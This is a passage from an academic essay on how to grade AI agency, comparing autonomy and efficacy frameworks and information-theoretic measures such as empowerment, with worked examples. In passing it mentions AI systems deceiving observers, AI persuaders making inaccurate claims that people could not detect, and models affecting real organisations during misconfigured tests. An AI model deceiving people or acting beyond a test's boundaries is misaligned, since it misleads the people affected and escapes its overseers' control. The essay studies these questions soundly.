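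The comparison with people supports Butlin. Someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming new memories can still play the piano, and the playing is still theirs. But fixed weights limit autonomy. If the makers of a game swapped the left and right commands, a version of DQN with fixed weights would keep steering into walls, while one that could still learn would recover. Dung's definition refers to what a system is able to learn, so he would presumably rate the version that can still learn higher. Anyone rating the origin of a system's behaviour should therefore specify whether the rating describes how the system acquired that behaviour or how far it can still change it.

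Language models complicate this because they can pick things up during a conversation while their weights stay the same. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model may play by them for the rest of the conversation. A coding agent may try a command, get an error message, find another command that works, and use that one from then on. Its behaviour changed because of what happened when it acted, as the bird's did.

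This can count as learning even though training had already given the model the ability to use whatever is in its text. Evolution gave the bird its ability to learn, and we still say that the bird learned about the pellets. A more serious difference is that the model loses the change when the next conversation starts, unless something stores the text, as in Dung's example of a chatbot that cannot carry knowledge from one dialogue to another. A scaffold that saves notes and supplies them again removes much of this difference, but the learner is then the combined system and not the model alone.

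It is less clear whether learning in a conversation meets Butlin's conditions, because he requires a process that functions to promote a particular kind of feedback. A coding agent that reruns a test until it passes comes close to having such a process, unlike a chatbot that remembers a user's name.

### Rewards that someone else chose

DQN learned its own way to raise the score, but its designers chose the score as the objective. They also chose the learning method, the games and when to stop training. This could make reinforcement learning look like an indirect way of designing behaviour, in which engineers specify the result and a computer works out the details.

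How much this matters depends on how much the reward leaves the system to discover. Rewarding a robot for each correct joint movement is almost the same as giving it the right answers, while rewarding it only for reaching the other side of the room leaves it far more to discover. AlphaZero's designers rewarded it for winning and did not know in advance what its best moves would be.

AlphaZero's behaviour originates in the system because the games it played against itself explain which moves it came to prefer. Its moves may surprise its designers, but surprise is only a sign of this origin and does not establish it. A bridge can also surprise its designer by collapsing, and nobody would call the collapse the bridge's own behaviour.

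Still, AlphaZero did not choose the goal of winning, just as the cat did not choose to want food. Cats evolved hunger and a taste for meat because ancestors with these traits left more offspring. A cat learns which cupboard holds the food and which noises bring its owner, but it did not set the standard of success that guides this learning. If a reward from outside makes a machine's behaviour less its own, then evolved desires seem to make a cat's behaviour less its own too.

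Evolution, unlike a designer, has no intentions. Dung worries that innate knowledge leaves a designer in control, and nobody controls the cat in this way. Butlin describes Russell and Norvig's idea more broadly, as independence from whatever information contributed to a system's initial form, which would include information from natural selection. On this broader reading, the spider's web is no more the spider's own than the first mower's route is the mower's, though on Dung's reading it may be.

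Animal breeding suggests that a designer's intentions cannot by themselves determine whether behaviour originates in a system. Shepherds bred collies to herd and nobody bred wolves to hunt, but it would be odd to conclude that a collie circling a flock is less the source of its behaviour than a wolf circling a deer. The shepherds' intentions do matter when we ask whose purposes the dog serves or who is responsible if it bites someone. If we discount them when judging whether the collie is the source of its behaviour, we need a further reason to count the designers' intentions against DQN being the source of its own.

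### Goals of one's own

One possible reason is that DQN's survival doesn't depend on how well it plays. It keeps running even if it loses every game, whereas a cat that never finds food dies. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference is essential to agency. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes a common view that the parts of a living thing work together in a way that gives it a special causal power over itself. The paper traces this view to a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues and a 2015 work by Moreno and Mossio.

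*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists three conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. The bacterium, their minimal agent, is an individual because its own activity maintains its boundary, and it interacts asymmetrically because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. It has norms because some of these exchanges keep it going and others would destroy it, so the standard by which it does well or badly comes from its own way of existing.

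The condition of asymmetry is hard to state precisely. A Moore machine, a common model in computer science, changes its internal state in response to inputs and produces outputs that depend on that state. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* observes that if we model both an agent and its environment this way, the mathematics does not distinguish the agent from the environment, because each responds to the other. The paper instead proposes a model with two levels. The lower level includes both the agent's body and its environment, and changes continuously. The higher level has a small number of distinct states and a law of its own that characterises the agent.

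A language model seems to fail at least two of the three conditions. Its weights are a file that a company stores and copies, and nothing the model writes maintains that file. It is also unclear what would count as the individual, since one set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once. Its standard of success comes from the people who built and trained it. They may withdraw a model that gives bad answers, but bad answers do not damage it as starvation damages a cat. On this view, its goals are set from outside, like a guided missile's target, and it has no agency to grade.

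But staying in existence may not create a standard of success at all. Bauer, who defends natural norms, quotes William James's objection from 1890 that we treat survival as a goal that exists in nature, when an animal's organs do not aim at it. James thought that if the organs work in a certain way, the animal will survive, but only an onlooker, or the animal itself if it is intelligent enough, can call this good.

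Something can also keep itself going without having a purpose. In an example that Butlin takes from the philosophy of biology, a leaking gas hose stays unrepaired because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because of its effects, but it isn't trying to persist. A defender of the biological view can answer that the leak doesn't regulate anything, whereas a bacterium regulates its behaviour by changing direction when conditions get worse. This is a fair answer, but it relies on regulation, which machines can also do.

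Living things also pursue goals that destroy them. A honeybee often dies after stinging a person, and a Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies. Evolution can explain these goals, but if the bee's goal is still its own, an agent's goals need not all help to maintain it. One could say that they only need to belong to something that maintains itself in other ways, but then it is less obvious why self-maintenance should set the standard by which stinging succeeds or fails.

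Butlin argues that standards of success can come instead from learning from feedback, just as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. On his account, a component has a function if selection or learning preserved it because of its effects, and a whole system has goals if learning selected its outputs for how they contribute to reward over a run of interaction. Taking the key in the imaginary game can therefore succeed or fail by DQN's own standard, even though it makes no difference to DQN's survival. James could object to this standard too, because the computer does not care about the score, just as the organs do not care about survival.

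Dung replies to such exclusions on more general grounds. He thinks an account of agency should be origin-neutral, so that it does not rule out systems that did not evolve, and should treat agency as multiply realisable, meaning that different materials and structures could support it. Otherwise, he argues, a machine that matched a human in behaviour and in how its parts functioned would not be an agent, which he finds implausible. He allows that research might show that only living things can be agents, but does not think this should be settled in advance by definition.

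This works well against the claim that only products of evolution, or only things made of cells, can act, but less well against a view based on how a system is organised. A robot that kept itself from falling apart by finding its own fuel and replacing its worn parts might count as maintaining itself, whatever it was made of. A defender of the biological view could count this robot as an agent and still deny that DQN is one.

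Origin-neutrality is also hard to reconcile with the learning requirement. If the origin of a system's behaviour does not matter to agency, DQN and its supervised copy should get the same rating, and so should a bird that learned to eat red pellets and one that hatched ready to eat them. Dung could keep both ideas by rating only what a system can still learn, however it acquired that ability. AlexNet and a version of DQN with fixed weights would then both get a low rating, although they acquired their behaviour in different ways.

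## Efficacy as acting on the world without help

A system can be autonomous, in that it starts itself and learns its own behaviour, but lack efficacy because it changes nothing around it. If someone puts the lawnmower that learned its own route up on blocks, it will still start every morning and turn its wheels, but it will no longer mow the lawn.

Dung calls a system efficacious if its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without anyone else's mediation or intervention. On his view, a system is more of an agent if its behaviour matters without support from others. He takes the idea from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023). Their paper *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* lists "directness of impact" among four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, and defines it as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in the loop.

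A system can do more of a task without affecting the world more directly, as a literature review shows. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write up the findings. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would do the rest itself, but the finished review would still have no effect until somebody read it.

Chan and colleagues also discuss factory robots, which may run for long periods without an operator. They regard these robots as autonomous but deny that they have agency, because the robots never act outside the factory and affect only the product they make. But a welding robot acts directly on steel, so it lacks range rather than directness, and Dung's definition doesn't mention range.

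### The human's place in the loop

Dung grades efficacy by how much a system needs someone else, usually a human, in the control loop. Consider an AI system that manages a greenhouse. If it only recommends that the gardener open the vents, she is fully in the loop and the system has no efficacy. If it opens the vents itself while she supervises, corrects and assists it, she is "on the loop" and its efficacy is low. If it successfully controls the greenhouse with no human assistance or monitoring, its efficacy is high.

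These terms come from research on automated driving, where their meaning was not settled either. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, noted that researchers often used "out of the loop" but had not agreed on its meaning.

The grades conflate who carries out the action with whether anyone is watching. If the gardener installs a camera and watches the system without ever intervening, its efficacy falls from high to low, even though the vents open exactly as they did before. Supervision already counts against a system's autonomy, so counting it under efficacy too would penalise the system twice. It would be clearer to grade efficacy only by who carries out the action.

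We also can't tell how much the gardener contributes from her place in the loop. The Gartner scale that IT-Online describes comes with a warning that agents which only give advice can anchor people's judgement, and that people who must approve every action may stop checking properly when they are tired or short of time. If the gardener opens the vents whenever the screen tells her to, a motor could replace her without changing the outcome. One could measure her contribution by how often the outcome would have differed if she had decided without the system's advice.

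### Impact and environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy as the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. They rate it by combining how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to human life and well-being.

They distinguish four degrees of impact. A system at the lowest degree can only observe its environment. One with constrained impact has few available actions or only small effects, usually local and temporary. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment. They suggest that researchers could measure this control through empowerment, the extent to which a system's actions can influence what it later senses.

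They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its outputs, decide what to do and act. In a physical environment, the system can handle objects without human help, and nobody can simply reset the results.

| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
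|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once a system can do more than observe, each step up in control or to a more consequential environment adds one level, so a more consequential environment can make up for less control. A program with complete control of a simulated city gets E.3, and so does a robot that can do little more than push a chair across a room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels only as a rough guide to potential impact and risk. They accept that the weight given to each environment may need to vary by use, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

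One of their examples is an AI financial adviser. If it can only recommend trades, its environment is mediated, because nothing happens until a client acts. If it has one client with modest savings, its impact is constrained, so it gets E.2. If thousands of clients followed its recommendations and permanently changed how a market worked, its impact would be intermediate and it would get E.3.

Now the client gives the adviser access to her brokerage account, and it starts executing trades worth millions of dollars. The physical row is the closest match for this environment because the trades are direct and hard to reverse, although shares are not tangible objects, as the definition requires. The environment is no longer mediated, since no person decides whether to carry out each trade, and it isn't simulated, since the market can't be reset. The physical row gives the adviser E.3 for a constrained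 impact or E.4 for an intermediate one.

The gap matters because much of what AI agents do falls into it. An agent that deletes files, sends emails or transfers money acts directly on the world outside any simulation, but not physically. A fourth row for digital environments would let the matrix separate an agent that can empty a bank account from one that can only advise its owner to do so.

### Influence through people

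Dung disagrees with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel about language models without tools. Dung says that such a model lacks even minimal efficacy because it only produces text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 E.2 for efficacy because its replies can influence what people think and decide, although it cannot do anything online or in the physical world by itself. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Dung rates how direct a system's effects are, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate how large they could be. But if influence through people can be as strong as direct action, it is less clear why a system that can only influence people should count as less of an agent.

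*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

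Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

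In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small and the participants were paid volunteers, but Claude led them to give more real money even though it could only write to them.

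During these experiments, the human persuaders could affect the participants only by typing, just as the AI could. If producing text gives a system no efficacy, the human persuaders had none in those conversations. Dung can fairly reply that he is rating everything a being can do, and humans can also act physically. But then a rating of zero reflects how few ways a system has of affecting the world, and is little guide to how much it can achieve through the ones it has.

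Acting through people is less dependable than acting directly, though. A program with access to the bonus account could have sent the charity the whole pound every time. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, only 48% supported it after talking to an AI. The changes in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. However, even a brief change of opinion can have lasting consequences, since someone persuaded on the morning of an election may vote before she changes her mind back.

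Another reason to distinguish the two kinds of influence is that a person who donates after a conversation could have decided otherwise, so the donation is her action even if the AI persuaded her. This is less true of someone who merely acts on whatever she is told, and the participants seem to have judged the arguments rather poorly. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also almost unable to tell when the AI was making things up. A human intermediary may therefore be a much weaker check than Dung's grades suggest.

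A system can also have effects through people that nobody intends. Chan and colleagues mention that a simple predictive algorithm, depending on how engineers train it, may shift its users' interests instead of becoming better at predicting them. Dung would give this system no efficacy, although it may influence many people. It would be more informative to record separately whether a system's effects pass through people's decisions and how large and reliable those effects are.

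### Ability and opportunity

A hurricane can flatten a town without human help, but it has no efficacy on Dung's account because it has no goals. Systems that do have goals can also have large effects that they don't control. For example, a trading program that seeks a small profit might sell so many shares by mistake that it crashes the market. Its goal-directed behaviour has affected the world directly, as Dung's definition requires, but the program hasn't achieved its goal, as his highest grade requires. A regulator should care about the crash whether or not the program could control it, but efficacy, as a measure of agency, should give more weight to effects that a system can steer toward its goals.

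Dung's hard case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move except to communicate with her eyes. He says that she is an agent and rates highly on every other dimension, but lacks efficacy and so has diminished agency. He doesn't say this of people with paraplegia, because they have many other ways of acting directly on their surroundings.

The verdict is consistent with what Dung says about language models, since she too can change things only by communicating with someone. But if her family gives her a computer that follows her eye movements, she can send messages, switch on the lights and buy shares without anyone's help. Her efficacy has risen sharply, although her goals, knowledge and ability to plan have not changed. It seems more accurate to say that she was always fully an agent and has gained the means to act. Dung can answer that agency is a capacity to act, and that the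 computer allows her to do more. Both descriptions are reasonable because "capacity" can mean either an ability or the opportunity to use it.

Prison also takes away opportunities. A man in a cell can still pick up a cup without assistance, so on Dung's definition he may be as efficacious as anyone, though only within his cell. On the matrix, his impact on his physical environment might drop from intermediate to constrained, but few people would conclude that imprisonment made him less of an agent. If he runs a criminal gang by letter, he has far more influence through other people than by acting directly.

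With software, an engineer can produce the same change by editing a single setting. A trading program connected to a practice account affects only a simulation. If she connects it to a real account, the same code can lose someone's savings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept this consequence, as they do for autonomy. This kind of rating gives a regulator the information she needs, because the danger also depends on what the program can reach. It is less helpful for comparing two programs as agents, because a program's rating can change when the program itself has not.

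Even persuasiveness depends partly on the setting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI models normally wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers told the models to write replies as short as the debaters' and delayed them to match the debaters' pace, the models lost their advantage and did no better than the coached debaters.

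A researcher who wants to measure only the system could leave efficacy out. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency for systems built on large language models: how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate and how persistently they pursue goals. None of these directly concerns what a system can affect. But under the proposal, insurers would also set prices according to a system's agency, and an insurer would surely want to know whether the trading program was connected to a real account.

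A better solution is to keep efficacy but treat it as a relation between a system and its setting, so that a rating applies to a system with particular tools in a particular environment. An evaluator could then compare two systems' abilities by giving them the same tools and environment and seeing what each could bring about.

### Simulated and real settings

Dung rates computer-controlled video game characters low in efficacy because their environment is only virtual, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give action in simulated environments their lowest efficacy rating. A low rating seems right for a program that plays chess against itself, but it is less obvious why being virtual should matter in general.

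Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in whether changes persist, whether someone can reverse them and what they mean for others. Changes in a virtual environment can be lasting, irreversible and important to other people. In an online game with thousands of players, a program might permanently destroy something that a player spent months building. A robot arm in a laboratory might knock over wooden blocks that a technician can stack again in a minute. If both have a constrained impact and the game counts as simulated, the matrix gives the robot arm E.3 and the program only E.1.

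A bank balance is a record on a computer, like a game character's store of gold, but people will hand over a house in exchange for a change in the bank's records. If acting on computer records were enough to make a system's efficacy low, a program trading in a real market would have low efficacy too. The consequences of changing a record, in a bank or a game, depend on who relies on it.

One could defend the distinction by defining a simulation as an environment whose effects stay inside it. This definition is better and fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's reference to controlled boundaries. But efficacy then depends on whether the boundary holds, and the people running a simulation can be wrong about that. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had affected real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anyone who rated those models' efficacy by the intended test setting would have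 underestimated it.

Dung thinks an observer can usually judge efficacy from a system's overt behaviour, except in the case of AI systems that deceive people. But deception isn't the only difficulty. The trading program may send the same orders to a practice account and to a real one, so an observer would have to find out where the orders went to tell whether the program was moving anyone's money.

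## Numerical measures of autonomy and control

The levels of autonomy and efficacy rely on an evaluator's judgement, such as whether a system does "most tasks" or has an "intermediate" impact. Some researchers have tried to calculate such properties instead, using information theory, the mathematics of communication. They treat an agent's actions as signals it sends and its later observations as signals it receives. The better the observations reveal which action the agent took, the more control it has. An evaluator still has to decide what counts as an action, an observation or part of the environment, and these choices can change the result considerably.

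### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A card drawn from a set of eight has an entropy of three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. In general, N equally likely outcomes give log₂ N bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others, there is less uncertainty, and the formula is

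H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A lamp that is on 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "on" is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a robot can press two buttons, "on" and "off", that control a lamp through faulty wiring. Each button works as labeled 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. If the robot presses the buttons equally often, the lamp is on half the time, so its entropy is one bit. Someone who knows which button the robot pressed still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The robot's choice therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the lamp.

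Mutual information between two variables does not show that one causes the other. If a man opens his umbrella whenever it starts to rain, the open umbrella carries information about whether the street will soon be wet, but it does not make the street wet.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general measure of something that many animals seem to seek. Sugar lets a bacterium survive longer and reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In each case the agent gains options. They defined empowerment as the greatest mutual information that an agent's actions could have with what it later senses:

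Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is an action or sequence of actions, S is the later observation, and p(a) is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. To rule out cases like the umbrella, an evaluator has to work out what would happen if someone set the agent's actions freely, rather than rely on how actions and observations usually occur together.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what an agent could do. If the robot presses "on" nine times in ten, its choices carry 0.21 bits of information about the lamp, and if it always presses "on" they carry none. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits in both cases, which is the information its choices would carry if it pressed the buttons equally often.

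When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and tell apart. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stay put, and can sense its position. In the open, it can end up on any of five squares after one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of its moves, so it can end up on only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

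The result also depends on how many steps ahead the evaluator looks. A prisoner in the middle of a three-by-three grid of squares has the same one-step empowerment as someone in an open field, since both can reach five squares. With two steps, the prisoner can reach nine squares (3.17 bits) and the person in the field can reach 13 (3.70 bits). With ten steps, the prisoner can still reach only nine, while the person in the field can reach 221 (7.79 bits).

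Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that an agent with 100 moves in a maze of 100 squares can reach any square from any other. Its empowerment is then 6.64 bits everywhere, so the measure can't distinguish good positions from bad ones. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than another.

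Empowerment does not depend on a system's goals. Dung's randomly moving robot has as much empowerment as a cat with the same moves and senses. In the open grid, choosing all five moves equally often even achieves the maximum. Empowerment may therefore help to rate efficacy, but it cannot show that something is an agent.

### What the agent can sense

A second experiment by Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the grid. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, because empowerment includes only effects that the agent can sense.

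Klyubin and colleagues deliberately define what an agent does solely by what it can perceive, so that measuring empowerment needs no outside view of the world. They give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, she will never know that she has this control. The definition is reasonable for explaining what an animal might try to do, but it would serve a regulator badly, because a trading program that can crash a market has no empowerment over the market if it receives no price data.

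An agent can also get a high score by sensing its own actions. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions produces a different observation, so the agent has the highest possible empowerment even if it changes nothing else. A language model is close to this case, since each word fragment it writes becomes part of its next input. If it can choose among 100,000 fragments, one choice can carry up to 16.6 bits into its later observations, even if nobody reads the text. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only observations outside the transcript, such as file contents or people's replies, but must then decide which of these matter.

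### Bits and the scale from 0 to 1

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring impact by empowerment. Their 2025 paper describes empowerment as a number between 0 and 1 and attributes this description to Klyubin and colleagues. Values below 0.33 indicate constrained impact, values from 0.33 up to 0.67 intermediate impact, and higher values comprehensive impact.

The original measure of empowerment is in bits and can exceed 1. The agent in the corner has more than 1 bit, and an agent in one of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments had 4.32 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also uses bits to measure the empowerment of a person acting alongside a robot. It gives an upper bound of T log₂ N for a person who takes T actions in a row, choosing from N actions each time.

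Dividing an agent's empowerment by such a bound would give a number between 0 and 1, but the number depends on the bound, so the cut-offs mean little until someone specifies which bound to use. With five actions and one move, the bound is 2.32 bits. The agent in the open then gets 1 and the agent in the corner gets 1.58 ÷ 2.32 = 0.68, so both have comprehensive impact. Dividing instead by the 6.64 bits needed to identify any square on a grid of 100 gives the agent in the open 0.35, which is intermediate, and the agent in the corner 0.24, which is constrained.

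Such ratings would still be a poor guide to the size of an agent's effects. A reliable switch for a night light and a reliable switch for a city's power supply each give their user one bit of control, and both would get a rating of 1.

### Instrumental divergence

Psychologists have studied a closely related measure. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, proposes that agency involves being able to affect the world differently by choosing one action over another. Instrumental divergence measures how far the available actions differ in the outcomes they are likely to produce. For two actions, with T₁(o) and T₂(o) as the probabilities of each outcome, it is

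ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log₂ [T₁(o) / T\*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂ [T₂(o) / T\*(o)]

where T\* is the average of T₁ and T₂. Statisticians call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Suppose one lever delivers food 90% of the time and water 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. Averaged over the two levers, food and water each have a probability of 0.5. Each half of the formula contains the sum 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5), which is 0.53, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. If both levers deliver food 90% of the time and water 10% of the time, each has the same probabilities as the average, so every logarithm is zero and the divergence is zero, however good the food is.

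The levers get the same score as the robot's faulty buttons because the two calculations are the same. If someone pulls each lever half the time, ½ is the probability of each action and T\*(o) is the overall probability of each outcome, so the formula gives the mutual information between action and outcome. Instrumental divergence is therefore what empowerment would be if the agent had to choose its actions equally often. It can never be greater than empowerment, but it can be slightly smaller. For example, if one lever always delivers food and the other delivers food or water with equal probability, the divergence is 0.31 bits and the empowerment is 0.32 bits. The agent achieves the higher figure by pulling the unpredictable lever only 40% of the time.

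Liljeholm leaves rewards out because desires change. Someone who is equally hungry and thirsty might have to choose between a room with the two different levers and a room with two identical levers, each of which delivers food or water with equal probability. Food and water are worth the same to her at that moment, so every lever in both rooms has the same expected value. After a large meal, she will want water more than food. In the first room she can switch levers to get it, but in the second it makes no difference which one she pulls. Ranking actions only by their present value leaves out this difference.

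### Do people prefer control?

Experiments suggest that people prefer high instrumental divergence, which means that the available options differ greatly in how likely they make each outcome. In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, participants repeatedly chose between two pairs of gambling options, knowing they could use only that pair for the rest of the round. They chose the pair with high divergence more often than the pair with none, even when both had the same expected value and equally varied outcomes.

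Participants could also choose whether to play for themselves or have the gambles made automatically. They preferred to play for themselves more often when the options had high divergence than when they had none. This is fairly weak evidence, with 24 people in the comparison and a p-value just under 0.04. But the pattern makes sense, as there is little point in choosing between options that do the same thing. The comparison also shows that control requires more than divergence, since two options can differ just as much when a computer selects between them, but the participant cannot use the difference.

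One could object that people may want control only because it earns them money. *Substance use and the value of control* describes a version of the task in which each outcome was a colour whose value changed unpredictably from round to round. Participants learned the values only after committing to a room. In a room that offered a free choice between different options, they could then go for whichever colour was worth the most, so preferring that room was simply good strategy.

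A brain-imaging experiment by Norton and Liljeholm partly answers the objection. They compared several models of how people chose between gambling rooms, and one that treated divergence as an additional reward predicted the choices better than models based only on a room's average or maximum payout. Activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex also followed this model's values. Liljeholm suggests that people may have come to value control for its own sake because it is so often useful. This would explain why they seek situations with high divergence, even though entering one gives them more opportunities rather than more ability.

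### Informational autonomy

Empowerment and instrumental divergence concern an agent's control over what happens next. A similar calculation can describe how far the agent's own condition, as opposed to its surroundings, determines what it does next. Informational autonomy is the mutual information between a system's past and its next state, for an observer who already knows the environment:

I(S′; S | E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S, E)

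S is the system's past or current state, S′ is its next state and E is the environment.

Suppose a cat in a silent house is hungry on half of all nights. If it is hungry, there is a 90% chance that it will be up an hour later, and if it is full, there is a 10% chance. An observer who knows only that the house is silent has one bit of uncertainty about whether the cat will be up. If she also knows whether it is hungry, she has 0.47 bits, so the cat scores the difference, 0.53. A chatbot that nobody prompts will certainly do nothing, so knowing its past cannot reduce the observer's uncertainty, and it scores zero. This agrees with the earlier comparison, in which the cat seemed more autonomous than the chatbot.

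But some very simple devices score higher than the cat. In the table, the observer knows how each device works and what its surroundings are like, but not its current state.

| Device | Informational autonomy |
|---|---|
| A lamp that is on exactly when it is dark outside | 0 bits |
| A display that shows the result of a new coin toss every second | 0 bits |
| A display that alternates between heads and tails, starting at random | 1 bit |
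| A metal plate on which someone engraved the result of one coin toss | 1 bit |

The plate gets a full bit even though it does nothing, because an observer can predict the engraving exactly from the plate's past but not at all from its surroundings. If a manufacturer stamps a random 20-bit serial number on a thermostat, the thermostat's score rises by 20 bits and its behaviour stays the same. Anything that persists and that an observer cannot infer from the surroundings raises the score. The measure can therefore indicate autonomy only in systems that already pursue goals, and only if the evaluator leaves out states that have no effect on behaviour.

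The plate's score also depends on how someone collects the data. If a researcher samples thousands of plates, half reading heads and half reading tails, the calculation gives one bit. If the researcher instead watches a single plate that reads heads for a year, there is no uncertainty to explain, so the calculation gives zero.

Gaining control over the environment can reduce the score. Suppose a robot stores the result of one coin toss, then starts keeping a lamp on for heads and off for tails. The lamp is part of the environment and reveals the stored result, so knowing the robot's past adds no information. The robot's score falls from one bit to zero, even though it now does more. An agent that writes its plans in a notebook would score lower for the same reason if the observer counted the notebook as part of the environment. For a language-model agent, the evaluator would have to decide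 whether the notes its scaffold saves belong to the agent or the environment.

Granger autonomy applies the same idea to measurements that vary continuously, such as temperature or speed. It is named after the economist Clive Granger, who tested whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. A researcher first predicts a system's next value from the environment's past, then adds the system's own past and predicts again. The score is the natural logarithm of the first error variance divided by the second. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The usual version uses linear equations, so it can miss nonlinear dependence.

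Both measures can overstate a system's autonomy when the observer doesn't know about something that influences it. For example, a street lamp that is on now will probably still be on in a minute. If the researcher forgot to record the daylight, the lamp's own past will seem to explain its behaviour. A researcher could easily leave out something important when studying a language model, because its surroundings include long texts written by many people.

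### Applying the measures to AI agents

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose empowerment as a measure of agency in AI and demonstrate it on a simple simulated agent. The agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave.

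At first the agent has one bit of empowerment, because left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so it expects the same from either. After visiting the cue, it expects a different result from each of its three actions and has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm, all its actions have the same result and it has zero bits. Wilson and colleagues describe these as intermediate, high and zero agency. The example shows how learning about a situation can give an agent more control over it. But if empowerment is a measure of agency itself, the agent stops being an agent when it reaches the cheese, and it is more natural to say that it is still an agent but has no options left.

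They also found that a standard software version of the maze would not have worked for their demonstration. It reports position, reward and context separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to different observations from the start, so the agent has maximal empowerment before it has learned anything. They therefore designed a smaller maze, and suggest that one might count only the observations an agent has preferences about.

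Language models also pose a practical problem, since nobody can list every text that an agent might write or read. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed an approximation called EELMA in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They record many runs of an agent and take from each turn the text the agent saw, the action it took and something it saw later. A language model converts these texts into lists of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. They then train networks to pick out the real later observation from those of other runs, once using only the earlier text and once using the action as well. The difference between the two sets of scores estimates how much knowing the action helps to predict what happens later.

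The researchers tested EELMA on text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. These games are small enough to calculate the answer directly, and EELMA's estimates put situations in much the same order as the calculated values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). EELMA also stayed accurate when the researchers described the same positions in varied language. In the grid game, its error was 0.05 bits, compared with about 0.30 for direct counting.

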